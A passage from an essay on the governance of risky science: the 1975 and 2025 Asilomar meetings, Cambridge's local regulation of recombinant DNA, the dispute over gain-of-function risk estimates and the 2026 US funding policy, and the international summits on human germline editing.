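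Baltimore had recognised the conflict of interest early. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes him describing in 1974 a dilemma between the "self-interest of scientists and the public interest". Self-interest cannot explain everything, because the biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, but it may have influenced the terms on which they resumed. The Cambridge board reported that its members never worried about lost grants or departing colleagues, a worry it called the "empathy factor". Most of the biologists at Asilomar must have had this worry.

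Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, criticizes Asilomar more for the questions it left out. With Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, she argues in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that scientists first narrow a dispute to the risks they know best and then expect everyone else to defer to them, so anyone who raises a larger question seems to have misunderstood the science. Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health", and they object that he took the right to push for granted. In their view, the citizens who later boycotted genetically modified crops and wrecked test plots were reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded.

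They are right about the agenda, but it is less clear that it caused the fight over genetically modified crops. Four days of talks among biologists could not have settled farming policy, and any parliament was free to take it up afterwards. The fault lies more with officials who treated an agreement on laboratory safety as if it covered the whole technology. Jasanoff and her co-authors point out that the Reagan administration later chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering and left the research almost free of oversight.

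Cambridge partly tests their argument, because laypeople ran the process there. The board did not take up the larger questions either. In a report that Scheffler quotes, it set philosophical questions aside as outside its task, because Sullivan had asked only about public health. So replacing scientists with citizens does not widen a debate if whoever sets their task keeps it narrow. Residents did notice hazards that the biologists had neglected. They asked where the sewers led, and critics warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. The ordinance also required laboratories to be free of rats and insects.

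Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that scientific self-regulation can win the public's acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". Events near Boston give him some support. The Genetics Institute, a biotechnology firm, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, which, unlike neighbouring Cambridge, had no ordinance on recombinant DNA. In early 1981, 200 residents came to a meeting, where an alderman asked why Somerville should not fear a technique that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The firm gave up on the site and settled in Cambridge in 1982. When Biogen, another biotechnology company, asked to expand in Cambridge that year, no residents came to object. The ordinance may have reassured them, but so may the prospect of jobs and taxes in a city that had lost much of its industry.

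Companies also came to prefer Cambridge's stricter rules. Biogen, which Walter Gilbert co-founded, first spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single government could hold it back. By 1980 its managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one reported from Geneva that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped the city write a new one. The firm accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and opposed only having to renew its permit every year. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry grow. The nearby universities must also have helped, so it is safer to conclude only that public control did not drive the industry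 away.

Cambridge's process was an incomplete model, however. The city gave full reasons for its 1977 decision on recombinant DNA, but a later court ruling implied that it did not have to. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged another of the city's health rules, a ban on storing certain toxic chemicals. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban and held that health authorities were not "obliged to provide a statement of the reasons" for a regulation. If the city had given no reasons in 1977, scientists would have had much less to contest.

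### Fifty years without a disaster

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. People who thought the pause unnecessary, as Watson did, can cite this as proof, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that in 1974 a careful observer saw one chance in ten that the technique was seriously dangerous, and thought that a dangerous technique would cause an epidemic within fifty years with probability one half. A safe technique would cause none. After fifty quiet years, the chance that the technique was dangerous all along would be

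0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5 percent.

She should be less worried, but the years without an accident have only halved her estimate of the risk. Precautions also make those years harder to interpret, because a lack of accidents may mean that the work was harmless or that containment succeeded.

After the NIH relaxed its rules, scientists and companies used recombinant DNA on an enormous scale, often with light precautions. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company said the organism was not dangerous, and the spill led to no known illness. Ordinary gene cloning evidently carried little risk. But this experience provides much less evidence about the experiments that biologists deferred in 1975, such as copying toxin genes in the bacteria available then.

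The signatories could not have known any of this in 1974, so their decision has to be judged on what they knew then. The strongest argument for the pause is that so little was lost. Most of the work stopped for seven months, and by the end biologists had a plan for safer bacteria. A short pause keeps *B*, the lost benefit in the expected-harm rule, small, so even a modest probability of disaster could justify it. A ten-year ban would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence.

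### The 2025 meeting

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for another conference in February 2025. This time the participants included social scientists, artists, activists, Indigenous representatives and many younger researchers. This wider range of participants addressed one criticism of the 1975 conference, but it also made agreement harder. Instead of adopting a joint statement, the participants published 27 separate "entreaties" over the following months, each of which needed the support of only 10 percent of attendees.

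The longest of these, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, by Yana Bromberg and others, argues that AI will speed up useful discoveries in biology but also make accidents and biological weapons more likely. It favours restricted access to risky tools and compulsory screening of orders for custom DNA, but concedes that many such safeguards do not exist yet or have not been properly tested. The participants suggested grading access to biological data and models by risk, much as laboratories grade containment. They did not take a position on training the most powerful general AI models.

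The discussions showed how easily one developer's restraint can fail. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes Evo 2, an AI model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its genomic training data. Within a month of publication, a user put the missing data back and posted the result online.

Making Science Public considers the 2025 outcome weaker than that of 1975, because people who sign an entreaty ask others to act without promising anything themselves, which leaves regulators no commitment to turn into a rule. But a single statement from such a varied group might have hidden real disagreement. Forty-nine organisations signed a protest calling the conference a closed-door event for people who stood to gain, and several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied but did not get a place.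 Participants hardly discussed research that makes viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had tried to raise it, and did not discuss editing human embryos at all.

In April 2026 another conference at Asilomar, on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, produced principles of its own. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, say that frontier AI developers have a "special responsibility" to anticipate nuclear and biological risks and should assess new capabilities before release. The conference's secretariat adopted the principles, so they don't bind any company.

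### When companies restrain themselves

Some AI companies have voluntarily delayed models and asked governments for rules, which raises the question of whether they could repeat what the biologists did in 1974. Only a few organisations can train the largest models, which makes agreement easier. But Berg and his colleagues had help from the NIH, which paid for much of the research and could make their promise a condition of its grants. No public funder has that power over the leading AI companies. A closer comparison is with the biotechnology firms of the late 1970s, which the NIH guidelines did not bind.

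The companies also have much more to lose by pausing. A biologist who waited seven months risked being second to publish, while an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to a rival, and each month of delay makes the promise to pause harder to keep. Cobb thinks a technology should be debated before it becomes commercial, because large financial interests soon make restriction almost impossible. That seems too gloomy, since Biogen accepted strict rules in exchange for certainty when it had millions at stake. But those rules let Biogen make its product. Its example suggests that AI companies might welcome licences and inspections, though it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban on their next model.

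Secrecy is probably the greatest difference. Pollack could object to Berg's experiment because he knew about it, and Cambridge's council learned of Harvard's laboratory from professors who disagreed with their own university. An AI company does not have to tell outsiders what it is training, and staff who object may have signed confidentiality agreements. Even experts who find out may be unable to check the company's claims, because they cannot afford to build a similar model.

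A city also could not easily fill the gap as Cambridge did. Cambridge could claim the right to decide because an escaped organism would reach its residents first. A town has good reason to regulate a data centre's noise and power demand, but a dangerous AI model may threaten people on other continents as much as the neighbours. Decisions about the model therefore belong to a national legislature, or to several acting together. If legislators wanted AI companies to keep watch on one another as the biologists did, they would first have to require the companies to disclose what they were training.

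## How much evidence of danger is enough: the gain-of-function pause

The biologists at Asilomar matched their precautions to a risk they judged by intuition. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, and scientists on both sides of the dispute estimated the danger numerically, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. Officials had to choose a policy anyway, which makes the episode a good test of how much evidence a state needs before it stops research that has hurt nobody.

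### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached much the same result with a different method. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some wild strain, though no single strain had them all. The same virus might therefore have already been evolving in the wild.

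That possibility was the main reason for doing the work. If health authorities know which mutations let the virus spread between mammals, they can look for them in birds and act before people fall ill, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale explains in Czopek (2026), *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?* Critics feared the same knowledge would help someone build a weapon. Fouchier had added to the alarm by calling his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

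Both groups had sent their results to journals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the methods. It later approved revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. The board had been addressing the risk that published information could be misused, and controlling publication suited that risk. But withholding a paper does not prevent a virus from escaping a laboratory, and the debate soon turned to accidents.

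In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, as *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* recounts. The pause lasted about a year, longer than biologists had waited after the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. It ended in early 2013, when the US Department of Health and Human Services was finishing a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the later American rules to that framework. The framework and the later rules each have a definition that triggers extra review, principles the research must satisfy, and a review by officials above the funding agency.

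### The funding pause of October 2014

In 2014 government laboratories in the United States mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. That October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

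The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, so about half resumed before the pause ended.

The pause was a fairly careful restriction in form. A virologist could tell from the text whether her virus was on the list, and the government had said it would use the time to commission a risk assessment and an ethical analysis and then decide on a permanent policy. But it had not set an end date, and the pause lasted more than three years. The pause also applied only to people who wanted federal money.

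### Two estimates of the same danger

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) made the best-known numerical case against the research in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They began with accident reports that American laboratories sent to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. Over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), four workers caught an infection in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

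They then assumed that an infected worker had between a 5 and a 60 percent chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could stop. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was therefore between

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent. For the death toll, they used past pandemics, in which 24 to 38 percent of people fell ill, and a wide range for the share of the sick who would die, from 1 percent to the 60 percent recorded for H5N1. In a world of 7 billion people, that gives between

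7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01 ≈ 17 million and 7 billion × 0.38 × 0.6 ≈ 1.6 billion

deaths. Multiplying the chance by the toll gives something close to the range they published, which was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures described an average laboratory and not his. None of the infections in the CDC's records involved a virus, so he put the starting rate at less than one infection per 70,000 workers per year. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked with animals in pairs, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would take the antiviral drug oseltamivir after any accident. He assumed that the cabinets, training and other precautions cut the risk by a factor of ten, that the vaccine stopped 65 percent of infections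 and that the drug stopped 80 percent of the rest:

0.000014 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0000001 per worker per year.

With ten workers, that comes to one infection in a million years. He then reduced the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. A vaccinated and treated person would shed a hundredth as much virus, quarantine would cut the number of contacts by another factor of a hundred, and a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well among people. Even starting from Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure of 60 percent, this leaves

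0.6 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00003.

Multiplying the two results gives an outbreak once every 33 billion years. Fouchier called this risk negligible and noted that the planet is only 5 billion years old.

### Where the gap comes from

The two estimates of pandemic risk differ by a factor of 40 million at both the low and high ends of their ranges. The gap comes from seven adjustments that multiply together. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, contested nearly all of them.

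| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk falls by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, per worker | about 14 | Viruses have infected laboratory workers in other countries, and many infections go unreported |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | about 3 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers, and a vaccine may not match a new strain |
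| Oseltamivir after an accident | 5 | It works only if somebody notices the accident |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, and only after prompt treatment |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary and assumes that somebody detects the infection |
| Ferret viruses spread less well in people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the research |

Fouchier admitted nobody knew how much safer his laboratory's precautions made it, and he regarded a factor of ten as a cautious guess. Because the factors are multiplied together, a guess like this can change the result a lot. If we remove the two numbers that Lipsitch and Inglesby called arbitrary, and use their figure of 8 for the virus that infected workers shed, the gap shrinks from 40 million to about 3,200. With the original range of death tolls, the expected loss would then be between half a death and 600 deaths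 per laboratory-year. That range still doesn't settle the matter, but a health ministry could debate it.

Fouchier's weakest assumption is probably that an accident would happen inside his laboratory. In three incidents that the CDC had recently reported, staff moved anthrax, Ebola virus or a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu out of high containment, believing it was harmless. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated colleagues do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the sample. If there were only a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's calculation missed a route like this, and the true risk in that case were Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the overall risk would be one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his published number. Three incidents that became public are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they show that dangerous pathogens can leave high containment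 this way.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's own infection rate may also be too low or too high. Its denominator includes laboratories at every biosafety level, as Fouchier pointed out, so the true rate for level 3 was probably higher than 0.2 percent. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' laboratories, which imply about a 1 percent chance of infection for every 2,000 hours a person works at level 3. But these records cover many pathogens and kinds of work, and Fouchier could fairly say that his laboratory was stricter than most. He reported no infections in a decade of experiments on how flu spreads.

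The argument about ferrets matters most for policy because it affects the benefits of the research as well as the risks. Suppose that only one in four viruses that spread between ferrets would also be dangerous to people. The risk of the research falls to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on it are false alarms, and health authorities spend their effort on strains that threaten nobody. Lipsitch and Inglesby rightly concluded that Fouchier could not use this doubt to lower the estimated risk without also lowering the promised benefits. Still, a warning system that is wrong three times in four may be worth having if checking a false alarm does much less harm than missing a pandemic.

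### The commissioned assessment

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, an American consulting firm, to assess the risks independently. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses Gryphon's figures, which put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would start a pandemic between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so the paper doubles the figure. It then multiplies by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research happens abroad, to get a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year.

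Gryphon's assessment, which neither side wrote, put the risk below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but much nearer to theirs than to Fouchier's. Gryphon's range covers the whole country, while the earlier estimates each cover a single laboratory. If ten American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a yearly chance of 0.1 to 1 percent, which is 10 to 50 times higher than Gryphon's. Ten laboratories like Fouchier's would, by his estimate, produce a risk roughly a million times lower than Gryphon's.

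Fouchier also pointed out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3 percent a year. That makes nature far more dangerous than any laboratory, but the experiments are justified only if they reduce that danger. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, American research would have to prevent about 3 percent of the natural ones to offset the top of Gryphon's range, and about 0.06 percent to offset the bottom. Nobody has shown that it prevents either share, though 0.06 percent is quite plausible.

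### Selgelid's ethical framework

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Some critics had already proposed fixed conditions for the research. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) relied on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, researchers may endanger human life only if the benefits are large enough and safer methods could not achieve them.

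Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, replaced pass-or-fail conditions with eight considerations, on each of which a study can do better or worse:

- how important the research question is;
- how likely the study is to answer it and to do more good than harm;
- whether safer research would bring the same benefit, and whether the researchers have reduced the risks;
- how well people could control the consequences if something went wrong;
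- whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or whom nobody would compensate;
- whether the decision reflects the values of citizens, including how much risk they are willing to take;
- how good the evidence is on all of these matters;
- whether other countries have been consulted and accept the work.

Each study then falls on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. This is more realistic than the Nuremberg conditions, because a moderately important study with excellent containment may be better than a vital one with poor containment. The rest of the debate had most neglected Selgelid's sixth consideration. Two people can accept the same estimate of pandemic risk and still disagree about whether to take it, and virologists have no special expertise on that question. Yet the argument took place in journals and federal agencies, mostly in technical language, according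 to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis.

But a spectrum gives little help to an official who has to approve or refuse a grant. Selgelid gives no weights for the eight considerations and no point on the spectrum at which funding should stop, so two careful reviewers could rank the same study very differently. A framework like this works best as a list of questions that officials must answer in public, but it doesn't give researchers the advance notice that a legitimate restriction should provide.

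### From case-by-case review to a new ban

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Proposals to make dangerous viruses more dangerous then had to pass an extra review before a funding decision, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer experiment could do the same job. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2018) thought this question was too narrow, because quite different experiments can serve the same values. For example, a study that leads to a better flu vaccine might save as many people as a study of how flu spreads, even though it answers a different question.

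The system satisfied few people. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), scientists described it as slow, opaque and restrictive, and said that shifting rules had discouraged even lower-risk studies. Covid-19 then turned the subject into a public controversy. The virus's origin is still disputed, and some people believe it came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where American money had supported experiments on distantly related bat viruses.

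In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). He, Inglesby and a colleague also urged Congress to extend it to research the government does not fund, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

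On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its replacement. Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy and required agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH said it would end support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the interim. The new policy came more than ten months late. By then NIH had stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

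### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and officials released it eight days later. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. The work must be research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

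1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life;
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
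6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The research must also be of a kind that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the ban as the first explicit federal prohibition of work that could endanger American lives.

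A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a single new review body has concluded that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The body will consist of officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. It must publish its members' names, should normally finish a review within 90 days, and must report every year on its recommendations. The body, which officials call an independent third party, is independent of the scientists and of any one agency but not of the government, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

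The lead scientist must first sign a statement on whether a project meets either definition, and the university certifies it. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, she must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The government may cancel the grants of anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from federal life science money for up to five years. It may also treat one employee's violation as the whole university's. A scientist can face these penalties for failing to recognise that her work met one of the definitions.

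Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity that the government lists as a concern. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, but if she asks for federal money to build it, the rules apply. A White House group will monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy mentions these risks but bans nothing because of them. The exemption protects a lot of harmless modelling, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which expressly counts information hazards among the harmful consequences of research. A finished design for a dangerous virus is a very clear example of such a hazard.

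The ban applies only to federal funding. According to a footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research altogether, and a working group will consider rules for privately funded work. Meanwhile, universities that take federal money must report privately funded research of this kind every year. The policy encourages laboratories that take none to comply, and warns that ignoring it may count against them if they apply later. So an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to carry out "in any circumstance" remains lawful for a company that can pay for it. The administration deserves some credit for this limit, because a president cannot create a new crime by issuing funding rules. But the limit weakens the safety argument, since an escaped virus is equally dangerous whoever paid for the research.

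### Criticism from both sides

Scientists who want tighter rules and scientists who don't made similar complaints about the policy's wording. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's drafters meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written" and the penalty high. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should fund safe facilities and training instead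 of banning the work.

The text supports their complaint. Scientists looking for new antibiotics sometimes make bacteria resistant to the old ones, which fits the third outcome. The fifth outcome covers any change in the hosts a virus can infect, which would include adapting viruses to chicken embryos until they become weak in people, a method virologists have used to make vaccines. The requirement of serious consequences would presumably exempt both, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But the scientist has to judge for herself, in writing, whether her work is exempt, with five years of funding at stake.

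The government defines "significant negative consequences" as an event with a substantially negative outcome, which is nearly circular. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) anticipated this problem in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*. They had served on the earlier federal review boards, which included a bioethicist, and they proposed a layered process to help institutions judge consequences for society.

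A narrow definition of dangerous gain-of-function research was available. Rogue Scholar's *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review in which Gene Godbold and colleagues found that only 15 of about 20,000 papers using the phrase "gain of function" describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. If the government means to stop only a few experiments like these, it could define them much more exactly.

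Agencies were supposed to clear up these doubts by issuing guidance. One part of the policy gives them 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which ends in January 2027. NIH adopted the 120-day deadline in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and promised to lift the suspension once the guidance and the review body were in place. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy as a future change, advised institutions to watch for guidance, and noted that the flagged projects remained paused. By then the projects had been paused for more than a year, and the suspension ends only when officials finish the guidance and set up the review body.

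### Who bears the burden of proof

The expected-harm rule cannot resolve a dispute like this one, because its answer depends on whose probability is used. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers, a laboratory would have to save at least 2,000 lives a year to justify its work. With Fouchier's numbers, saving one person every twenty years would be enough. Whoever has to prove their case will therefore usually lose. Officials can't show that Fouchier is wrong, as a presumption in favour of research would require, and he can't show that he is right, as a strict precautionary rule would require. Legislators drafting AI bills face the same choice when they set a standard of proof.

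Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and the distinction is useful here. Laboratories should have the duty to produce evidence, because they hold the accident records. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of infection, and that reporting systems are poor where they exist at all. If a laboratory has not looked for infections, its record of none is weak evidence that none occurred. Counting that record in the laboratory's favour would be unfair to its neighbours, and a state that withheld funding until the laboratory supplied better records would be asking for something the laboratory can provide.

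The state should have to justify the severity of any restriction it imposes. The two sides were closer on policy than in their risk estimates. Fouchier thought the research should restart only in laboratories with safeguards comparable to his own at Erasmus. Even if his risk estimate is right, it applies only to such laboratories, so a government that accepts it still has grounds for strict licensing. To forbid the work everywhere, the government has to show that people will defeat good containment by mistake, for example by sending out a live sample that they think is dead. The CDC incidents are real evidence of this, but whether they are enough depends on how often such mistakes happen, which a government can investigate.

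The best justification for the 2014 pause is that it shifted the burden to researchers only for a limited set of viruses, while the government gathered evidence and exempted urgent work. Its three-year length is harder to defend, since Gryphon's assessment was available well before the pause ended. The 2026 policy also shifts the burden, but permanently, with a review every four years and no end date. It contains no estimate of risk, not even a range.

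### Is vague wording a failure of legitimacy?

A restriction can be unwise without being illegitimate, and one might say that a badly drafted restriction is only unwise. American law gives this view some support where public money is concerned. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a vague instruction to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants, partly because vagueness matters less when the government funds work than when it punishes people. A scientist denied a grant under an unclear rule has lost something she had no right to.

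That reasoning fits the refusal of a single grant, but not a rule that can cut off a scientist's existing grants, bar her from her field's main source of funding for five years and expose her university to the same penalties. This would end most academic virologists' careers, and the government may do it to a scientist for failing to recognise that a project had crossed a line that Lipsitch and Gronvall cannot locate either. The two flu estimates show how this could happen to an honest person. The government asks whether research "could" have grave consequences and sets no minimum probability, so a scientist who thinks like Fouchier and one who thinks like Lipsitch could describe the same experiment accurately and sign opposite statements.

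Defenders of the policy can answer that an exact list will miss some dangerous experiments, because no drafter can foresee them all. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, and a laboratory could have made something worse from a fourth. The 2026 policy closes that gap because it goes by risk. But a broad standard is tolerable only if people can find out in advance how it applies to them. The review body could make this possible by giving scientists a binding answer within its 90 days and publishing its reasons, so that later applicants could learn from earlier cases. A scientist who relied on its answer should then be safe from penalties.

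Until something like that exists, the rule is too vague to be legitimate in the sense that matters to the people under it, because they have to guess what the state forbids and are punished if they guess wrong. The vagueness also harms safety. A scientist who fears the penalty may abandon a harmless tuberculosis project, while one who trusts her own containment may sign the form and carry on with a dangerous flu experiment.

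## Whether moral objections can justify a ban: editing the human germline

Many opponents of heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change, would object even if scientists proved it safe. They say that the unborn cannot consent, that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, that disabled people would lose standing, and that the practice offends human dignity. This case is harder for liberals than the flu dispute, in which both sides wanted fewer people to die in pandemics and disagreed about the probability of harm. The harm principle gives no weight to moral disapproval as such, and public reason excludes justifications that depend on beliefs only some citizens hold.

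Most restrictions on germline editing still allow laboratory research. In many countries a biologist may edit an embryo in a dish, study it and destroy it, but may not start a pregnancy with it. This rule looks like a limit on an application, which is easier to justify than a limit on inquiry, but it also limits inquiry, because nobody can learn how edited people fare over a lifetime without creating some.

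### Who would use it

CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair machinery then rewrites the sequence there. Doctors already use it on somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, and American regulators approved such a treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. In an embryo, the tool may cut in the wrong place, or change some cells and miss others. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this second fault, called mosaicism, is hard to rule out because clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo that passes may still contain faulty cells. Newer tools, base editors, rewrite single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The news page of the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy lists a June 2026 report that base editing in human embryos fixed some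 mutations and created others.

Most couples who risk passing on a disease can avoid doing so without editing, by using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), testing the embryos and implanting a healthy one. This fails only when every embryo will inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve such parents. A 2020 report from American and British academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India are in this position for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

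So a ban does little harm to society in total, though it may deny an affected couple their only chance of a healthy child related to both of them. People who fear where the technology would lead also worry about the small numbers, because a company cannot build much of a business on a dozen births a year and might turn to enhancement instead. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry, who co-founded a biotechnology company, drew the same conclusion approvingly, with a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement".

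### Three summits and two conditions

In December 2015 scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Washington for the first international summit on human gene editing. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Paul Berg sat on it, 41 years after both signed the letter on recombinant DNA. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" and "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

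Perhaps half of the six concerns the committee listed would disappear if the editing tools became perfect. The others included inequality, coercion and the morality of deliberately altering human evolution. The committee also acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate activities within its own territory, although all nations share the human genome.

The second summit took place in Hong Kong in November 2018, again with Baltimore as chair. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still called clinical use irresponsible, but it no longer required consensus. Its new criteria included a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects", which a committee can give without anyone's agreement. The statement also said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible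 translational pathway" towards clinical trials, so scientists were planning how to proceed before the public had been asked whether they should.

By the third summit, in London, that confidence had gone. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) held that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and proposed no pathway. Its minimum conditions are reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal permission, and rigorous oversight. It noted that societal debate had not concluded, but did not make concluding it a condition. Legal permission is a better condition than consensus because a parliament can grant or refuse it, and everyone can tell which it has done.

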